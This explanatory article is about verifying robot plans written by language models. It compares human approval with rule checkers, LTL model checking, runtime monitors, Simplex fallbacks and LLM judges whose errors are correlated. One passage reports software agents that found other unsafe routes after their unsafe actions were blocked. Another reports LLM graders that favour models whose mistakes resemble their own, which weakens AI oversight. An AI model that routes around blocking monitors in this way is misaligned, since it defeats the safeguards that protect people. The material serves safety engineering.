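# Can robot plans be verified without a human in the loop?

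## Robot plans, automatic checks and human confirmation

Plan verification means deciding, before a robot moves, whether its plan meets stated requirements. A plan is a sequence of actions, which may include branches, that the robot commits to before it acts. Engineers once wrote most plans by hand or computed them with specialised search programs. Many robots now act on plans that a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, writes from an ordinary sentence. Each of these plans is new, so a person or a program must decide whether it may run. Traditionally, a person read the plan or a summary of it and confirmed it. How far software can take over that confirmation depends on what the check has to establish and how well people do the same job.

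### From a sentence to turning wheels

Suppose a delivery robot, a wheeled box with no arm, works on one floor of a research building. An office worker types, "Take the parcel from reception to the chemistry lab, and stay out of the east corridor until the exam is over."

The sentence goes to the planner, the program that writes the plan, together with a description of the robot and the building. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) includes such a description for a test robot of this kind, with fifteen skills, eighteen named locations and ten safety rules. The rules cover speed, stairwells, emergency exits, battery charge and who may give orders, among other things. For the parcel, the planner might produce this plan: drive to reception; wait until someone has loaded the parcel and shut the lid; if the exam is over, take the east corridor, otherwise the west; drive to the chemistry lab; alert the recipient;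 unlock the lid.

Ordinary navigation software carries out each "drive to" step in this plan by finding a path, steering around obstacles and sending commands to the motors. For the simulated warehouse robot in *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), for example, the language model picks a goal position and a standard navigation package drives the robot there. Whoever approves the plan therefore approves the choice and order of the steps, and leaves the motion to other safeguards. Some robots skip the plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, which may leave a checker no written plan to examine.

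Confirmation usually comes after the robot plans and before it moves. The service robot in *GenComUI* (2025) goes through the task with its user and generates its program only after the user's final confirmation. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that in more than a third of the papers it covered, the robot could ask for confirmation. The five-stage design for farm robots in *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) includes an "approval" stage that either a person or an automatic arbiter can carry out.

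*LEASH* (2026) checks the instruction before any planning, checks each proposed action, and pauses the robot before steps it may be unable to undo, such as opening a gripper or pouring. The parcel robot should pause in the same way before unlocking the lid, since a parcel given to the wrong person may not be returned.

### Four questions about a plan

"Is this plan all right?" runs together four questions, and software is much better placed to answer some of them than others.

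A plan is well formed if it calls only skills that the robot has, gives each skill the inputs it needs, and names only places that exist. Software can check this completely, because everything relevant is in the plan and the list of skills, but it is the least informative of the four checks. Derner had small language models write plans for 142 unsafe instructions, in six configurations, and then added a static checker that looked for undefined skills, unknown locations and broken numeric limits. The models went ahead with three of the 852 cases without the checker and three with it.

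Automatic checks can test whether the robot can carry out a plan, including whether its battery will last, the doors are wide enough and the route avoids stairs. *SHRIMP* (2026) tests plans for a robot arm by computing where the arm and the objects should be after each step, then checking whether the gripper can reach its target and whether anything will collide on the way. The result is only as reliable as the world model, the checker's description of the robot, its surroundings and the effects of its actions. If a trolley is blocking the west corridor but isn't on the map, the parcel plan passes the check and the robot gets stuck.

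The safety of a robot's plan is partly physical and partly dependent on context. Engineers have good methods for the physical part, such as keeping the robot clear of people and limiting its force. Context is harder to check. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter on physical motion cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in the circumstances, while a program that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. Software can test a plan against any rule that somebody has written down precisely, but it cannot supply a rule that nobody thought of. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. The paper takes its definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable risk, from ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery. People have to decide which risks are unacceptable,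 and data about the building cannot settle that question.

A plan can be well formed, feasible and within every written rule, and still not do what the user meant. An instruction that mentions "the chemistry lab" is ambiguous if the building has two. Obi and colleagues use the command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", where neither the type of bottle nor its contents are known, so the robot could deliver the wrong one. Turning the instruction into a specification, meaning requirements written so that software can test them, does not remove the problem. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, notes that a plan can satisfy a specification that itself misrepresents the instruction.

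Software can narrow the possibilities here by comparing the plan with the sentence or by asking, but only the person who spoke knows what they meant. A human operator in a remote control room who approves the parcel plan has no better access to the office worker's intention than the software has.

### Kinds of checker

A rule checker compares each step with a fixed list of conditions, for example that the robot never enters a stairwell. A simulator runs the plan in a virtual copy of the world and records what happens, so it covers only the runs that someone tried. A model checker searches all behaviours of a model for one that breaks the specification, which engineers usually write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A second language model can check the plan against the instruction and produce a written verdict, but not a proof. *VerifyLLM* (2025) uses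 a language model to examine robot plans before execution.

A runtime monitor works later than all of these, during execution, and stops or corrects the robot when some condition fails. WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026) describes delivery robots with a simple monitor that lowers the robot's top speed when a pedestrian comes within a certain distance and stops it if the person comes closer.

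Designers often combine several kinds of check. In Obi and colleagues' system, a language model lists possible hazards, fixed rules determine whether the command may go ahead, a static check examines the finished plan, and a monitor halts the robot if a condition fails during execution. Research leans towards checking before execution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models, in software as well as robotics. It classed 15 as checking before execution, eight during it and six afterwards. The other nine were not tied to a particular stage.

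### Three ways to be wrong or unsure

A checker's approval of a plan that it should have stopped is a false acceptance. Its refusal of an acceptable plan is a false rejection. Many checkers can also defer, which means passing the case to a person instead of approving or rejecting it. Suppose a checker handles 1,000 plans, with these invented results:

| Verdict | Acceptable plans | Plans it should stop |
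|---|---:|---:|
| Approved | 846 | 4 |
| Rejected | 27 | 80 |
| Deferred to a person | 27 | 16 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The checker made 4 false acceptances, 27 false rejections and 43 deferrals. It accepted 4 percent of the bad plans, but bad plans make up less than half a percent of the 850 it approved. Both figures are correct, so a writer could easily quote only the one that sounds better. A checker could also avoid false acceptances entirely by approving nothing, which is why Obi and colleagues count accepted safe tasks, accepted unsafe tasks and deferrals separately.

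The errors differ in severity. An unsafe action can injure someone, refusing a reasonable request makes the robot useless, and an unnecessary question takes up a person's time. Derner assigns penalties of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for an unnecessary question and 2 for a question about an unsafe instruction. The last penalty is above 1 because the person may insist on the instruction. It corresponds to a robot that carries out a confirmed unsafe instruction one time in twenty.

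Penalties like these can be used to work out when the robot should ask. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is clear, and suppose that otherwise it is unsafe. The average penalty is 20(1 − *p*) for going ahead, *p* + 2(1 − *p*) for asking, and 4*p* for refusing. Going ahead has the lowest average penalty when *p* exceeds 18/19, or about 95 percent, and refusing has the lowest when *p* is below 40 percent. Between those values, the robot should ask.

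We can apply the same weights to the table if we assume that every plan in the right-hand column is dangerous. The checker's mistakes and questions then add up to a penalty of 247, compared with 1,100 for asking a person about all 1,000 plans and 2,000 for running everything unchecked. These weights are Derner's stated preference, not a measurement, and they matter a great deal. At 20 per dangerous run, the 27 false rejections add more to the penalty than the 4 false acceptances (108 against 80). If the weight is raised to 100, the false acceptances add 400, which is most of the total.

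### Approving a plan, watching a robot, approving a system

People can control a robot's plans at different points. With a human in the loop, a plan does not run until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, plans run by default and a person can intervene. People can also approve the whole system before use, deciding which plans it may run, where, and with which checks.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. If the robot would do nothing in the person's absence, the person is a gate; if it would carry on, the person is a switch. An influential older scale of automation treats "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" as neighbouring levels, although the robot stops without a response in the first case and proceeds without one in the second.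 By the same test, a compulsory click counts as a gate, however routine it has become.

Decisions made in advance are harder to classify. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can set the distance that triggers it. They count this as human involvement only if someone can revise the setting after seeing how the system behaves. They treat a sign-off that nobody revisits as part of the design.

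The term "in the loop" comes from control engineering, where the loop is the path from sensor to controller to motor and back. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop conveys little about what that person does. The objection is fair, and for robot plans the remedy is to specify who can stop which plan, when, and with what information.

Plans are well suited to human approval. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends it for separate decisions made at long intervals, and gives trajectory planning as its example. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), in industries such as energy and defence, described human approval as the current default, but many expected a move to supervision as confidence grows.

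### Why drop the approval of each plan, and why keep it

The usual complaint about human confirmation is that it causes delays. Zuzuárregui and Carpin call requests for confirmation "often tedious", and *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that needless questions make exchanges inefficient and frustrate users. Farm robots also often work where there is no network, so a robot that needs remote approval has to wait in the field when it can't reach the approver.

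If a robot makes ten plans an hour and a person needs thirty seconds to read each one, twelve robots take up all of that person's time. Delivery companies already seem to exceed that number. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes remote staff who each watch twenty robots or more. About 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States, and an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* expects 8,000 within three years.

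Zuzuárregui and Carpin want software to check plans because they design for farmers, who cannot be expected to read temporal logic. But this lack of expertise also weakens the existing human check, since a user who cannot read the plan can still press "approve", and that approval means very little.

One reason to keep a person in the loop is that instructions can be ambiguous. The person who gave the instruction can quickly say what they meant, while software can only guess or ask. Another reason is that a robot's mistakes can injure people. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that a man in New Jersey suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury after a delivery robot hit his bicycle. Human approval of the robot's plan probably would not have helped him, because a person reading the route in advance could hardly have foreseen the cyclist.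 A monitor on the robot or a supervisor watching its cameras might have prevented the collision. The risk of injury is therefore a strong reason to have some safeguard, but a weaker reason to require human approval of plans.

Responsibility is another reason to keep a human in the loop, and it applies even if the person is no better than an automatic check at finding mistakes. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a human in the loop gives people confidence that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. This works only if the person has a real opportunity to catch the mistake. An operator with two seconds to review each plan would be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance to catch.

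### The standard of comparison

Every kind of checker makes errors, so automatic checks should be compared with the human check they would replace. Baum and Laux observe that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without real judgment, is in the loop but provides no oversight. Human approval should therefore be tested on the same plans as the software, with the same information, and both should be measured by false acceptances, false rejections and time spent. The invented checker above, which missed 4 bad plans in 100, would be worse than a reader who misses 1 but much better than a tired reader who misses 20.

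The result may well differ between the four questions. A person can add almost nothing to a program that checks a plan's form by comparing each step with a list. But the person who gave the instruction has information about what they intended that no program has, and they can use it to check the plan if it is described in words they can follow.

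## What a formal proof about a plan establishes

A model checker searches every behaviour of its model, so a pass amounts to a proof. This makes it the strongest software candidate to replace human confirmation, at least where somebody can write the requirement down. A plan short enough to check by hand shows what the proof covers.

### States, traces and temporal operators

Suppose a hospital robot with an arm has to carry a box of dressings from the loading dock to a ward, and the hospital forbids it to take cargo through the kitchen. A state is everything the checker tracks at one moment. Here, that is the robot's location and three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is carrying the box ("carrying"), whether it is in the kitchen ("kitchen"), and whether the box is in the ward ("box at ward"). An action such as "pick up box" leads from one state to another. Running a plan through the world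 model produces a trace, the sequence of states from start to finish.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about traces. It combines the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if, then") with four operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | *p* holds in the next state |
| F *p* | *p* holds now or in some later state |
| G *p* | *p* holds now and in every later state |
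| *p* U *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds in every state before that |

The formula ¬ward U carrying requires the robot to stay out of the ward until it has picked up the box. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) uses X in a rule for an outdoor robot: G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity). Whenever the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not send a speed command in the next step.

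Logicians first defined LTL for traces that never end. Plans end, so Dantas and colleagues use a version for finite traces. In this version, X *p* is false in the last state whatever *p* is, because there is no next state.

### A four-step plan, checked by hand

The specification for the errand is G(carrying → ¬kitchen) ∧ F(box at ward), which means that the robot is never in the kitchen while carrying the box, and that at some point the box is in the ward. The plan is to go to the dock, pick up the box, go to the ward, and put down the box. In the world model, the route from the dock to the ward runs along the main corridor, so "go to ward" passes through an extra state. "Box at ward" becomes true only when the robot puts the box down.

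| State | Action | Location | Carrying | Kitchen | Box at ward | Carrying → ¬kitchen |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | charging bay | no | no | no | true |
| 1 | go to dock | dock | no | no | no | true |
| 2 | pick up box | dock | yes | no | no | true |
| 3 | go to ward, under way | corridor | yes | no | no | true |
| 4 | go to ward, arrived | ward | yes | no | no | true |
| 5 | put down box | ward | no | no | yes | true |

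In states 0, 1 and 5 the robot carries nothing, so a statement that begins "if carrying" is automatically true. In states 2 to 4 the robot carries the box but is not in the kitchen. The last column is therefore true in every row, which establishes the G part. State 5 establishes the F part, so the plan satisfies the specification.

Suppose the planner inserts "go to kitchen" after "pick up box". The trace begins: charging bay, dock, dock with box, kitchen with box. In the fourth state "carrying" and "kitchen" are both true, so the G part fails, and the four states form a counterexample. Nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix, and Yang and colleagues define a safety property as a requirement for which every violating trace starts with one.

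F(box at ward) fails differently. If the plan ends after "go to ward", the robot is in the ward but still holding the box. The counterexample is the whole trace, because one more action would have satisfied the formula.

### Plans that branch

A plan with branches has a different trace for each set of sensor readings. To cover them all, a model checker first turns the plan into an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows, and combines it with the world model. Each state of the combined model pairs a point in the plan with a condition of the world. The checker then negates the specification and searches the combined model for a trace that satisfies the negation. Any such trace is a counterexample. If a complete search finds none, every trace satisfies the specification.

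Yang and colleagues applied this procedure to programs that the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote for small robots. Their world model assumes very little. It has 2^*n* states for *n* yes-or-no sensor readings, and any state can follow any other, so people and objects may appear or vanish at every step. For two of the programs, the checker produced counterexamples that a tester could easily have missed. One program, for a right turn, stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. In the counterexample, another pedestrian arrives after the stop. The other program was meant to fetch a backpack from a lounge, under a rule that the robot may ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are in the room. In the counterexample, someone takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person about a backpack that is no longer there.

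The time needed to check a plan depends on how much it branches. A plan with one known path needs a single pass, as in the table above. With *k* independent yes-or-no sensor outcomes, there can be 2^*k* paths, which is 1,024 for ten outcomes and about a billion for thirty. At a thousand paths a second, checking them all takes about a second for ten outcomes and about twelve days for thirty.

Model checkers often do much better than this, because they store states instead of listing paths. Suppose the robot finds a door shut, goes round, and rejoins its route. It ends up in the same state as if the door had been open, so the checker examines the rest of the plan only once. Thirty such doors give a billion paths but only about a hundred states. The saving disappears if the robot has to report at the end which doors were shut, since every combination of open and shut doors is then a separate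 state.

The checking program can itself contain errors. In *Specification*, Rozier describes a large comparison of model checkers on a related task, deciding whether an LTL formula can be satisfied at all. The symbolic tools, which represent whole sets of states compactly, always gave the right answer, but none of the explicit tools, which go through states one at a time, did. One defence is to keep the part that must be right very small. According to Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), that core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code in KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving machines.

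### The two premises

A successful check proves that, in this model, every trace of this plan satisfies this formula. It follows that the plan is safe if the world model is right and the specification matches what was intended, but both conditions have to be established by other means. Platzer gives the example of a file called bouncing-ball.kyx, which contains a proof about a bouncing ball. Renaming the file car.kyx and proving it again does not make a car safer, because the model still describes a ball.

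If a cleaner leaves a floor machine across the main corridor, the navigation software routes the robot through the kitchen, the shortest free way to the ward. The real trace then begins with charging bay, dock, dock with box, kitchen with box. This is the earlier counterexample, but now the plan that passed has produced it. The proof is still valid, but only for its world model, in which the corridor is always free.

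An engineer could add the detour to the model, so that "go to ward" may lead through either the corridor or the kitchen. The checker would then reject the plan, and the planner would have to produce one such as "take the corridor, and wait if it is blocked". This plan keeps the robot out of the kitchen, but delivery can no longer be proved, because the model now allows the corridor to stay blocked forever. To prove delivery, the engineer has to assume that the corridor eventually clears. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes an earlier recovery method that prompted users for this kind of assumption. However good the checker is, a model that allows more events gives a more robust proof but lets fewer useful plans pass. If the model allows anything to happen, nobody can prove that a box will arrive.

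Now suppose the corridor is clear and the model is perfect. The robot reaches the ward and puts the box down in front of the emergency exit, and patients fall over it during a fire that night. The plan still met its specification in full, because "box at ward" is true and the robot never entered the kitchen. The specification had no rule about exits because nobody had thought to include one.

Rules that people did write can also mean less than they seem to. F(box at ward) is true if the box is at the ward at any point, even if the robot takes it away a minute later. The formula for "gets there and stays" is F G(box at ward). A robot that never picks anything up satisfies G(carrying → ¬kitchen). Similarly, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of industrial control programs in which sabotaged programs that never finish running would have satisfied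 the obvious rule for a safe valve.

### Checking the model's assumptions during execution

The world model is the easier of the two premises to protect, because the robot can detect many of the model's failures with a runtime monitor that compares each event with what the model allows.

Meng and Kress-Gazit generate such a monitor automatically from the assumptions in the specification. After each step, the monitor checks whether the assumptions permit the combination of the previous state, the action, and the new state. In their example, a robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle without sharing a region with an obstacle. The user has assumed that the obstacle will stay in a parallel walkway, but it moves into the aisle while the robot is still in the assembly area, and the monitor detects the violation. The software relaxes the assumption, finds that the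 robot's existing skills can no longer guarantee the task, and adds a skill that uses the walkway. If it can't find a suitable skill, it stops and reports failure.

The hospital robot's monitor would need to act early. If it inspects each route the navigation software proposes, it could reject the kitchen detour before the robot moves. A monitor that checks only which room the robot is in would raise the alarm after the box was already in the kitchen.

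Somebody still has to decide which assumptions to monitor. ModelPlex, a method that Platzer describes, derives the monitor from the safety proof. It works on models that combine a controller's decisions with the physics of motion, the kind that researchers have used to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots. Most of the proof is finished in advance, leaving a set of conditions on measurements that the monitor tests during operation. For the bouncing ball, one condition is that the ball leaves the ground exactly as fast as it arrived. A real ball fails this test because it loses energy at each bounce, while the modeled ball loses none. The alarm is correct because the proof does not apply to the real ball. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors measure only part of the state.

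When a ModelPlex monitor raises an alarm, it overrides the controller and switches to a safe fallback. Trusted fallbacks predate ModelPlex, and their standard form is the Simplex architecture. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes its three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple controller with a safety proof, and verified logic that decides when to switch between them. The Boeing 777 has a version of this architecture. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

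Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, and it can protect against human errors as well as software errors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

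The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a vehicle heading for a wall, which needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop if it brakes at rate *a* from speed *v*. A hospital robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 0.75 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres. If it is one metre from a bed at that speed, a collision is already inevitable. The monitor must therefore track the stopping distance as well as the gap, and switch with enough margin to cover the time until its next check.

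This arrangement suits robots whose plans come from a language model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. A hospital could replace the language model every few months and keep the same proof about the brakes.

The guarantee is narrow, however. Braking can enforce the G part of the specification, but it can't get the boxes delivered. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. They cite a study of software agents in which 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

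The monitor also relies on a model, though a smaller one. If the floor is wet, the model's braking distance is wrong. If the sensors miss a person, the trusted controller might not brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses the sensor problem by applying the Simplex idea to perception, so that a learned component and a safety component interpret the sensor data together.

### When there is no safe way to stop

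All this assumes that the simple controller can reach a safe state and remain there. For a wheeled robot, standing still is usually safe, but a robot that stops in a lift doorway could block a resuscitation team. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can fall back to a circle that it can safely keep flying, and that a spacecraft can fall back to a safe orbit.

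Walking humanoids are a harder case because an ordinary industrial emergency stop cuts the power, and a humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The robot has to stand and balance to be safe, which depends on a complicated controller continuing to work. The Siemens team built a work cell for a humanoid with a light curtain, an emergency button and a safety-rated control computer. Using established methods, they could assess everything up to the point where the stop command leaves that computer, but they could not certify what the robot does next.

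A given stopping controller succeeds from some states and not others. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulate stops from many moments in a task and train a neural network to predict which will succeed. The network can then trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which stopping would fail. Ding and colleagues observe that this gives probabilistic confidence, not a guarantee that an authority could certify.

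In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a controller brought a simulated humanoid safely to a stop from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting positions outside its training data, and failed from the remaining 6,500 or so. When a safe stop looks impossible, the system switches to a controlled fall as the least bad option.

### Joining programs that have already passed

A robot that works all day runs many short programs one after another, and checking every possible sequence would take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem that would make this unnecessary: if each program satisfies a safety property, then so does any chain of them. Ten programs with ten binary sensor outcomes each have at most 10,240 paths when checked separately, compared with up to 2^100 (about 10^30) when joined.

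The theorem applies only to safety properties, so it cannot show that a robot running a chain of programs will ever deliver anything. It also requires all the programs to use the same vocabulary of yes-or-no facts. Finally, the step from the end of one program to the start of the next must not complete a bad prefix, which is a sequence of states that already violates the safety property. For example, if the property forbids carrying a box into the kitchen, a robot that finishes one program holding a box must not begin the next one in the kitchen.

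These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose the hospital adds an infection rule that the robot must never enter the ward once it has been in the isolation room, or G(isolation room → G ¬ward). One program takes the robot from the isolation room to the corridor, and another takes it from the corridor to the ward. Each program obeys the rule when run alone, and so does the step that joins them, because the robot stays in the corridor. But running the first program and then the second breaks the rule, because the robot goes from the isolation room to the ward.

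In the published proof, a joined trace counts as safe if both halves and the join are safe. This reasoning fails when a violation consists of one event from each half. It is valid for rules whose violations occur within a single state or two neighbouring states. Every rule Yang and colleagues tested is of this kind, including the pedestrian rule.

Engineers can often rewrite a rule that depends on earlier states as one that a single state can break. In the hospital example, the world model could include a fact called "contaminated", which becomes true in the isolation room and remains true until someone disinfects the robot. The infection rule then becomes G(contaminated → ¬ward). If the checker starts each program from every possible state, contaminated or not, the corridor-to-ward program fails even when checked alone.

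### Who writes the specification?

Monitors and fallbacks guard against errors in the world model, but they don't address the box in front of the emergency exit, which is a problem with the specification. Rozier argues that specification is the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems, because "garbage in, garbage out" applies to proofs too.

Rozier's evidence comes from work on automated air traffic control. For one protocol, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the model checker then ran for less than ten. In a later study comparing many possible designs, preparing the inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, while the 1,620 automatic checks took about five minutes each, or about 135 hours in total. Preparation took much longer than checking in both cases, but it included modeling the system as well as writing the specification, and the figures don't separate the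 two. Rozier has other reasons for singling out the specification. Some critical systems never get a formal set of requirements. Where written requirements exist, they may mix what the system is, how it should behave, and legal language about why it complies, sometimes in one sentence.

Specifications are also hard to generate automatically. Software can extract rules from an existing program, but any faults in that program then become part of the specification. Language models can translate requirements from English into formulas, but the formulas are often grammatical and mean something different from the English.

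Software can easily find some errors in a specification. Rozier recommends checking whether each rule can be satisfied, whether its negation can, and whether all the rules can hold together. If the hospital also required the robot to collect meals from the kitchen, the last check would show that no plan can obey both that requirement and the ban on cargo in the kitchen. Another test finds rules that hold only because their condition never arises, as with the robot that never picks anything up. Coverage tests look for behaviour that no rule addresses. They might show that no rule restricts where in the ward the robot puts the box, but only if the model distinguishes locations within the ward. If it records only "ward", the tests can't detect that the box might block an emergency exit.

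The best reply to Rozier's argument is that people can write a few general rules, validate them carefully once, and have software apply them to everything the robot does, instead of writing a full specification for every plan. Yang, Raman and colleagues built such a system in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. A designer states constraints in English, such as closing the fridge after opening it. A language model translates them into LTL, and a person who can read LTL confirms the translation. Software then checks each action the robot's planner proposes, blocks any that would break a constraint, and sends the planner the reason so that it can propose another. A person still has to approve the rules, but not each plan. The system also depends on the world model, because *Plug in the Safety Chip* assumes perfect knowledge of the relevant facts and of what each action does.

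Reusing general rules across plans can save considerable time. Suppose a hospital spends 100 hours on its rules, as much as the air traffic team spent on its first protocol. If a person needs 30 seconds to read a plan, the hospital recovers the 100 hours after 12,000 plans. Twenty robots making ten plans an hour each reach that number in 60 hours of operation. The rules still need occasional maintenance, for example when the hospital moves the kitchen or buys a robot that carries food.

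How well the reply succeeds depends on the kind of requirement. Li and colleagues judge that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and forbidden areas, are easier to specify and enforce than the intent of a new instruction, provided that the robot's sensors and controls support the check. In the hospital's specification, G(carrying → ¬kitchen) is a stable requirement that can be validated once and applied to every errand. But F(box at ward) comes from one request, and if the nurse who made it meant a different ward, no general rule will reveal the mistake.

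## Error rates, test counts and calibrated requests for help

A checker that cannot prove a plan is right, as with the nurse's choice of ward, will sometimes be wrong. Adding a second checker can help, but how much depends on whether both miss errors in the same plans.

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad, and each checker misses 10 percent of bad plans. Checker A alone lets 5 bad plans through. If checker B's misses are unrelated to A's, B misses 10 percent of those 5, which leaves 0.5, or one bad plan for every 2,000 written. But if B misses half of what A missed, 2.5 get through. B's overall miss rate is 10 percent in both cases, so testing each checker separately would not reveal the difference.

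Adding B also means refusing more good plans. If each checker wrongly refuses 2 percent of the 950 good plans, A alone refuses 19, and two independent checkers together refuse about 38. Checkers that share their mistakes refuse fewer good plans, but B then also catches few of the bad plans that A misses.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random picks would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

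The 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that B misses what A missed. It matters less for a checker that answers yes or no, which has only one way to be wrong, than for one that works out its own plan and compares the two. That second kind of checker approves a bad plan whenever it has made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

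*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in models that graded written answers without an answer key. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). Across 130 models, the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

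*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the measurements closest to a yes-or-no plan check. Its judges chose the better of two responses, so each choice was either right or wrong. On a general benchmark, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of smaller models that anyone can download had a correlation of 0.21, but its members were right less than two-thirds of the time. On a safety benchmark, the three large models were right 71 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time.

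These correlations can be put into the example of the 50 bad plans. If both checkers miss a share *m* of bad plans and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then B misses a share *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*) of the plans that A missed. For *m* = 10 percent:

| Correlation of misses | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Bad plans that pass both |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 0.21 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 0.44 | 50% | 2.5 |
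| 0.56 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 |

If A and B were as correlated as the three large models, B would remove only two of the five bad plans that A let through. This is an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues tested judgments of written responses, and the correlation for robot plans could be higher or lower.

Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. A panel of *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, and this number can't exceed 1/*ρ* however large the panel is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of items, taking the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The same measure gave between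 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators, so people also share mistakes, but less than the models did.

If any checker can stop a plan, a bad plan gets through only when every checker misses it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more checkers, pairwise correlations do not determine how often that happens. On a mathematics benchmark, all 67 language models that Chen tested failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. A few of those 17 problems could have faulty answer keys, which would also make every model appear to fail. But if there are even a few cases that every language model gets wrong, adding more language models will not catch them.

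### Choosing a checker for a planner

A model is a poor choice for checking its own plans. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions. They measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct before checking. Checking helped least when models judged their own answers, somewhat more when they judged answers from other models in their family, and most when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

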